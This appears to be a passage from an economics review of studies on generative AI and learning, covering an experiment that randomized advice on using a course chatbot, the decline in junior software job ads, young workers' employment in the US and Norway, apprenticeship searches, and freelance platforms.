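Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption* (DP 18513), avoided self-selection by randomizing advice on how to use AI. The experiment ran in an econometrics course at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile between August and December 2025. Students could use the free version of ChatGPT to open an assistant that Gallegos had built from ten semesters of course materials. The paper does not name the underlying model.

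Before the midterm, a random third of the students received three emails encouraging them to try the assistant. Before the final exam, a newly drawn random half received three emails with instructions to paste into the assistant. One told the assistant to act as a tutor, withhold the final answer and ask the student to complete each next step. The others asked it to set and correct practice questions, and to check its own solutions for mistakes. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

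| Emails | Students analyzed | Change in share using the assistant | Effect on exam grade | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement, September | 303 | +11 points | +0.05 SD | −0.17 to +0.28 |
| Guidance, November | 289 | +11 points | +0.22 SD | +0.02 to +0.41 |

The effect of guidance was 0.21 standard deviations, according to the abstract. Guidance also raised the share of students who passed the final exam by about 13 percentage points, from 65 percent. The gains came on questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple choice. Both sets of emails increased use by the same amount, so the extra users alone can hardly explain the better results in November.

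Still, the contrast between encouragement and guidance is less firm than the title suggests. The range for encouragement includes 0.21 SD, so encouragement could have worked as well as guidance without the experiment detecting it. The guidance emails may also have improved students' study habits in general, since setting yourself practice questions helps with or without a chatbot. But about a third of the comparison group also reported seeing the guidance, some through classmates, so the measured effect of guidance is probably too small.

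These experiments show that people can learn with a chatbot and keep at least some of what they learned, and Gallegos's results suggest that a few emails of advice can make a difference. They provide much less evidence about employees. Students aim to know the material and are examined on it, whereas employees usually aim to finish the work, and if a report is good, nobody may ask whether they could have written it alone. Contractor and Reyes also held the available time fixed, so students who saved time on writing could spend it on reading, but an employee might get another report to write. And the students were learning something new, while experienced workers might lose existing skills through lack of practice, which would take much longer than a week to show.

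Contractor and Reyes cite a few studies of working adults, with mixed results. Customer support agents appeared to learn from their AI assistant. Autor and colleagues (2026) found that senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting tool, but junior ones did not. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test taken without AI.

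## Hiring, career choice and freelance work

Beginners can only learn on the job if someone hires them. AI that makes each beginner more productive could lead employers to hire fewer of them, or to hire more if demand for the cheaper work grows enough.

### Advertisements for software developers

Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (DP 18723), examined what US employers asked for in software developer ads before and after ChatGPT's release. They used about 5.7 million online ads from January 2019 to March 2025, supplied by the data company Lightcast. They counted ads asking for up to three years of experience as junior and those asking for four or more as senior.

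Between the year before the release and the year after it, junior ads fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. Senior ads were falling too. The sample shrank from 45,473 ads in October 2022 to 18,923 a year later, although this exaggerates the decline because the sample leaves out job titles with fewer than five ads in a city that month. As a hypothetical example, if senior ads dropped from 100 to 50, junior ads would have dropped from 100 to about 43. Juniors would have lost 57 openings, but only 7 of them because employers turned away from juniors in particular.

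The main estimate excludes ads that list no experience requirement. The share of these ads rose from 30 to 35 percent while the junior share fell from 20 to 15 percent, so some employers may have stopped stating a low requirement. Westby and colleagues report similar results when they predict the missing requirement from the rest of the ad.

The harder problem is that technology firms were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom, and such firms may drop beginners first. Westby and colleagues therefore looked at other computer and mathematical occupations, where junior ads also fell by about 14 percent relative to senior ads. In software, they fell by a further 11 to 13 percent. So about half of the shift away from junior developers was common to computer jobs in general. AI could have caused part of that common shift, since many of the other jobs are exposed to it too. Together, the two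 declines imply a fall of about 25 percent in software, well above the main estimate of 14 to 15 percent, and Westby and colleagues do not reconcile the two estimates.

The results showed no clear change for junior mechanical engineers, whose work an LLM can do less of. But a slump in the technology industry would probably have spared mechanical engineers too, so this comparison can't separate the effects of AI from those of the slump.

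The timing is also uncertain. The main monthly estimates show little sign of a shift before November 2022, but in their breakdown by industry, Westby and colleagues describe junior ads as losing ground from mid-2022. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, also dates the decline in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT and concludes that something else caused it.

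Employers also asked for more experience. The average requirement rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, an increase of about four months. When Westby and colleagues recalculated the average with the old mix of job titles and the new requirements, it rose by 0.35 years. With the new mix and the old requirements, it rose by only 0.01. So employers were asking for more experience for the same job titles, and Westby and colleagues conclude that AI led employers to require more of juniors. However, earlier research by Modestino, which the paper cites, found that employers also raise their requirements when jobs are scarce and applicants plentiful, as they were for developers in 2023.

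AI skills didn't protect junior workers from falling demand. Between October 2022 and October 2024, job ads asking for AI skills fell 46 percent for junior positions, from 1,915 to 1,029, and 9 percent for senior ones, from 4,338 to 3,934. The paper gives these falls as 86.1 and 10.3 percent, apparently because the authors divided by the later number instead of the earlier one.

Westby and colleagues also find that the remaining junior jobs shifted toward soft skills, but the evidence is thin. The largest gain by far was in interpersonal communication, at 21 percentage points above prediction, but the prediction was zero because they had extended one year's downward trend in a straight line. The next largest gain, in problem solving, was under 4 points.

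### Young people on the payroll

Job advertisements don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that AI may even lead employers to post more jobs they have less intention of filling. They used payroll records from ADP, a company that pays wages on behalf of other firms. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

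They ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score and divided them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11 percent after November 2022. In the other three fifths it grew by about 10 percent. The shortfall compared with keeping pace is therefore:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19, or 19 percent

By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Departures of young workers became less frequent in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and they fell at least as much in the most exposed.

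Three other studies made similar comparisons. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, used government records to compare industries within states instead of occupations. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026, DP 18767) used Norwegian registers of all private-sector employees from January 2021 to February 2026. *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026), a CESifo paper, used Norwegian registers from 2015 to March 2025.

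| Study | Ages | More exposed group | Employment result for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | 22–25 | Top two fifths of occupations | 19 percent below the other three fifths' pace |
| Tucker, US | 22–24 | Top fifth of industry-and-state groups | Fell 12 percent in ten quarters, while less exposed industries were stable |
| Hernæs and Kostøl, Norway | 21–30 | Top fifth of occupations | 2 percent above the bottom fifth (range −2 to +7) |
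| Hernæs and Kostøl, Norway | 22–25 | Top fifth of occupations, larger firms | 3 percent below the bottom fifth on average, about 30 percent below by February 2026 |
| Facius and Iacono, Norway | 22–25 | Highly exposed occupations | Slightly lower, not statistically significant |

Hernæs and Kostøl find the American pattern in some occupations. The share of 21- to 30-year-olds working as software developers fell by about 18 percent after October 2022, while the share working as electricians held steady. But the most exposed fifth of private-sector jobs also includes many sales and finance jobs, and employment in that fifth as a whole kept pace with employment in the least exposed fifth. Among people aged 21 to 60, employment grew by 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed.

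This is weaker evidence that ChatGPT had no effect than the narrow range in the table suggests. That range assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT, but they had not done so before its release. When Hernæs and Kostøl allow the groups to drift apart by as much after the release as they had before, the range for ages 21 to 30 runs from about −38 to +74 percent, which is consistent with a large effect in either direction.

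The result for ages 22 to 25 matters most for the comparison with the US, because the analysis uses an earlier version of the American design. The most and least exposed groups moved together until early 2025, and then a gap opened quickly. Facius and Iacono could not have seen it, since their data stop in March 2025. The gap rests on ten months of data with wide margins of error, so it may close again, but it is relevant to any claim that Norway is the country where AI has not hurt young workers. In Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026), Iacono said it was "simply too early to tell".

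### Why the results differ

Low use of AI probably does not explain Norway's results. Norwegian SciTech News reports that 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Norway's strong job protection and collective wage agreements may matter more, but similar countries have had different results. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, attribute the trends there to demography. Hernæs and Kostøl, however, cite a 5.5 percent fall in Sweden among exposed workers aged 22 to 25, compared with less exposed colleagues at the same employers.

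The choice of exposure score also doesn't explain much, at least between the ADP study and DP 18767, which both use the score by Eloundou and colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried five other measures and got similar results. But Hernæs and Kostøl had to translate the American occupation codes into Norwegian ones, and more than half of the Norwegian codes have only a partial match. Errors from these partial matches would tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

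Data coverage probably matters more. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than average, and the main analysis follows only firms that survived the whole period. If young people moved to firms outside the sample, their moves would look like lost jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP data. In the survey, the gap was only 2 points, which is not statistically different from zero and makes the US look much more like Norway.

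The two American sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, so the decline in office industries seems real. They differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, and without weights the gap is about 5 points instead of 2. The 19 percent figure may therefore not apply to the whole country.

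Rising interest rates are another possible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it, crediting the suggestion to *Looking for the Ladder*, a critique of the ADP study by the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, the decline for young workers stays at 18 percentage points (the figure is slightly different here because it compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed). Their measure of that reaction comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to monetary policy. Norway also raised its rates steeply, so interest rates alone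 can't explain why the two countries differ.

Education makes a larger difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, their 18-point decline shrinks to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge people get from a degree, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

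Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young people's employment in them has fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations since its mid-2020 peak, but 13 of those points only reversed the boom. When Facius and Iacono repeated one of their estimates with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT, they found larger effects for most ages than with the real date.

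The ADP study's best evidence that AI played a role comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its chatbot Claude and whether they hand the task over or work on it with Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation, but not in those where they mostly collaborate. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. In Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl see a hint of the same pattern from the second half of 2025, though their estimates are not significant.

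Hernæs and Kostøl report that Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces that had adopted chatbots with ones that had not, and concluded that adoption did not drive the decline in early-career employment in Denmark. Competition from firms that use AI could still have contributed to the decline, since it also affects firms that don't.

AI seems to explain why the American gap has widened since 2025 better than it explains why the gap began. Tucker finds that hiring of young people dropped within weeks of ChatGPT's release, which was too soon for many employers to have reorganized their work around it. The gap was still growing in 2026, when many more firms were using AI and interest rates had come down.

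*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (Hellsten, Khanna and colleagues, 2025, DP 18267) covers AI in general. It compared Swedish firms that won a subsidy for adopting AI with firms that did not. The subsidised firms advertised more jobs over five years, but the study found no detectable change in employment.

### What young people look for

Hernæs and Kostøl point out that young people, as well as employers, may have changed their behaviour, since employment in exposed occupations would also fall if young people avoided them. Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (2023), in *'This Time It's Different'* (DP 16638), found early signs of this in Switzerland. Young people's searches for apprenticeships fell strongly after ChatGPT's release and stayed low, which the researchers interpret as a sign of great uncertainty.

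The fall was larger for occupations with many cognitive tasks and high language demands. It was also larger for occupations that experts had considered fairly safe from automation, so young people seem to have revised their view of which jobs were safe. Whether the work was routine made no difference, although earlier computer technology was usually aimed at routine work.

Teenagers who search for an apprenticeship may not end up in that occupation, and some may have started asking a chatbot about apprenticeships instead of searching for them. That switch could explain a general fall in searches, but it would not so easily explain why searches fell more for language-heavy occupations.

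Starting pay and the fall in junior advertisements suggest that the American decline reflects weaker demand from employers as well as young people's reluctance. If reluctance were the main reason, employers would be competing for the few who still applied, and starting pay should have risen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no obvious relation between exposure and young recruits' starting pay, although pay can be slow to react and their data leave out bonuses and shares.

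Chatbots may also change what an employer can learn from an application. A good cover letter helps an employer identify stronger applicants only if weaker ones find it harder to write, and an LLM can write one for anybody. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright examine this problem in DP 18442. If employers stop trusting letters, they may rely more on work experience, which beginners don't have. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (DP 18517) studied employers' use of AI and found that fewer people applied when an LLM would evaluate them, with a larger drop among women.

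### Freelance platforms

Some of the earliest signs of falling demand came from websites where clients hire freelancers for single jobs. The main studies of these platforms appeared outside the IZA series. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in CESifo working paper 10601, found that freelancers on Upwork in the occupations most affected by ChatGPT got less work and earned less. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for skills that ChatGPT can replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent below its earlier trend. Westby and colleagues cite similar research in which demand for writing and coding fell sharply and the remaining jobs tended to be more complex.

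These falls are much larger than most of those in the employment records, partly because employment falls more slowly than hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees and normally replaces the 20 who leave each year. If it halves its hiring, it still has 90 juniors a year later, so a 50 percent fall in hiring reduces employment by only 10 percent. On a freelance platform every job is a new hire, so if clients halve their hiring, the number of jobs immediately falls by 50 percent.

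Freelance jobs are also easier to replace. A client who wants a product description translated needs only that one task done, and doesn't need a freelancer if ChatGPT does it well enough. An employed translator may also check other people's work, deal with customers and know which terms the company prefers. And the client can just not post the next job, whereas an employer may have to give notice or pay compensation.

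For these reasons, a fall of 20 to 50 percent on a platform does not reliably predict what will happen to employees in the same line of work. It may not measure the freelancers' loss of income either, because some will have found clients elsewhere.
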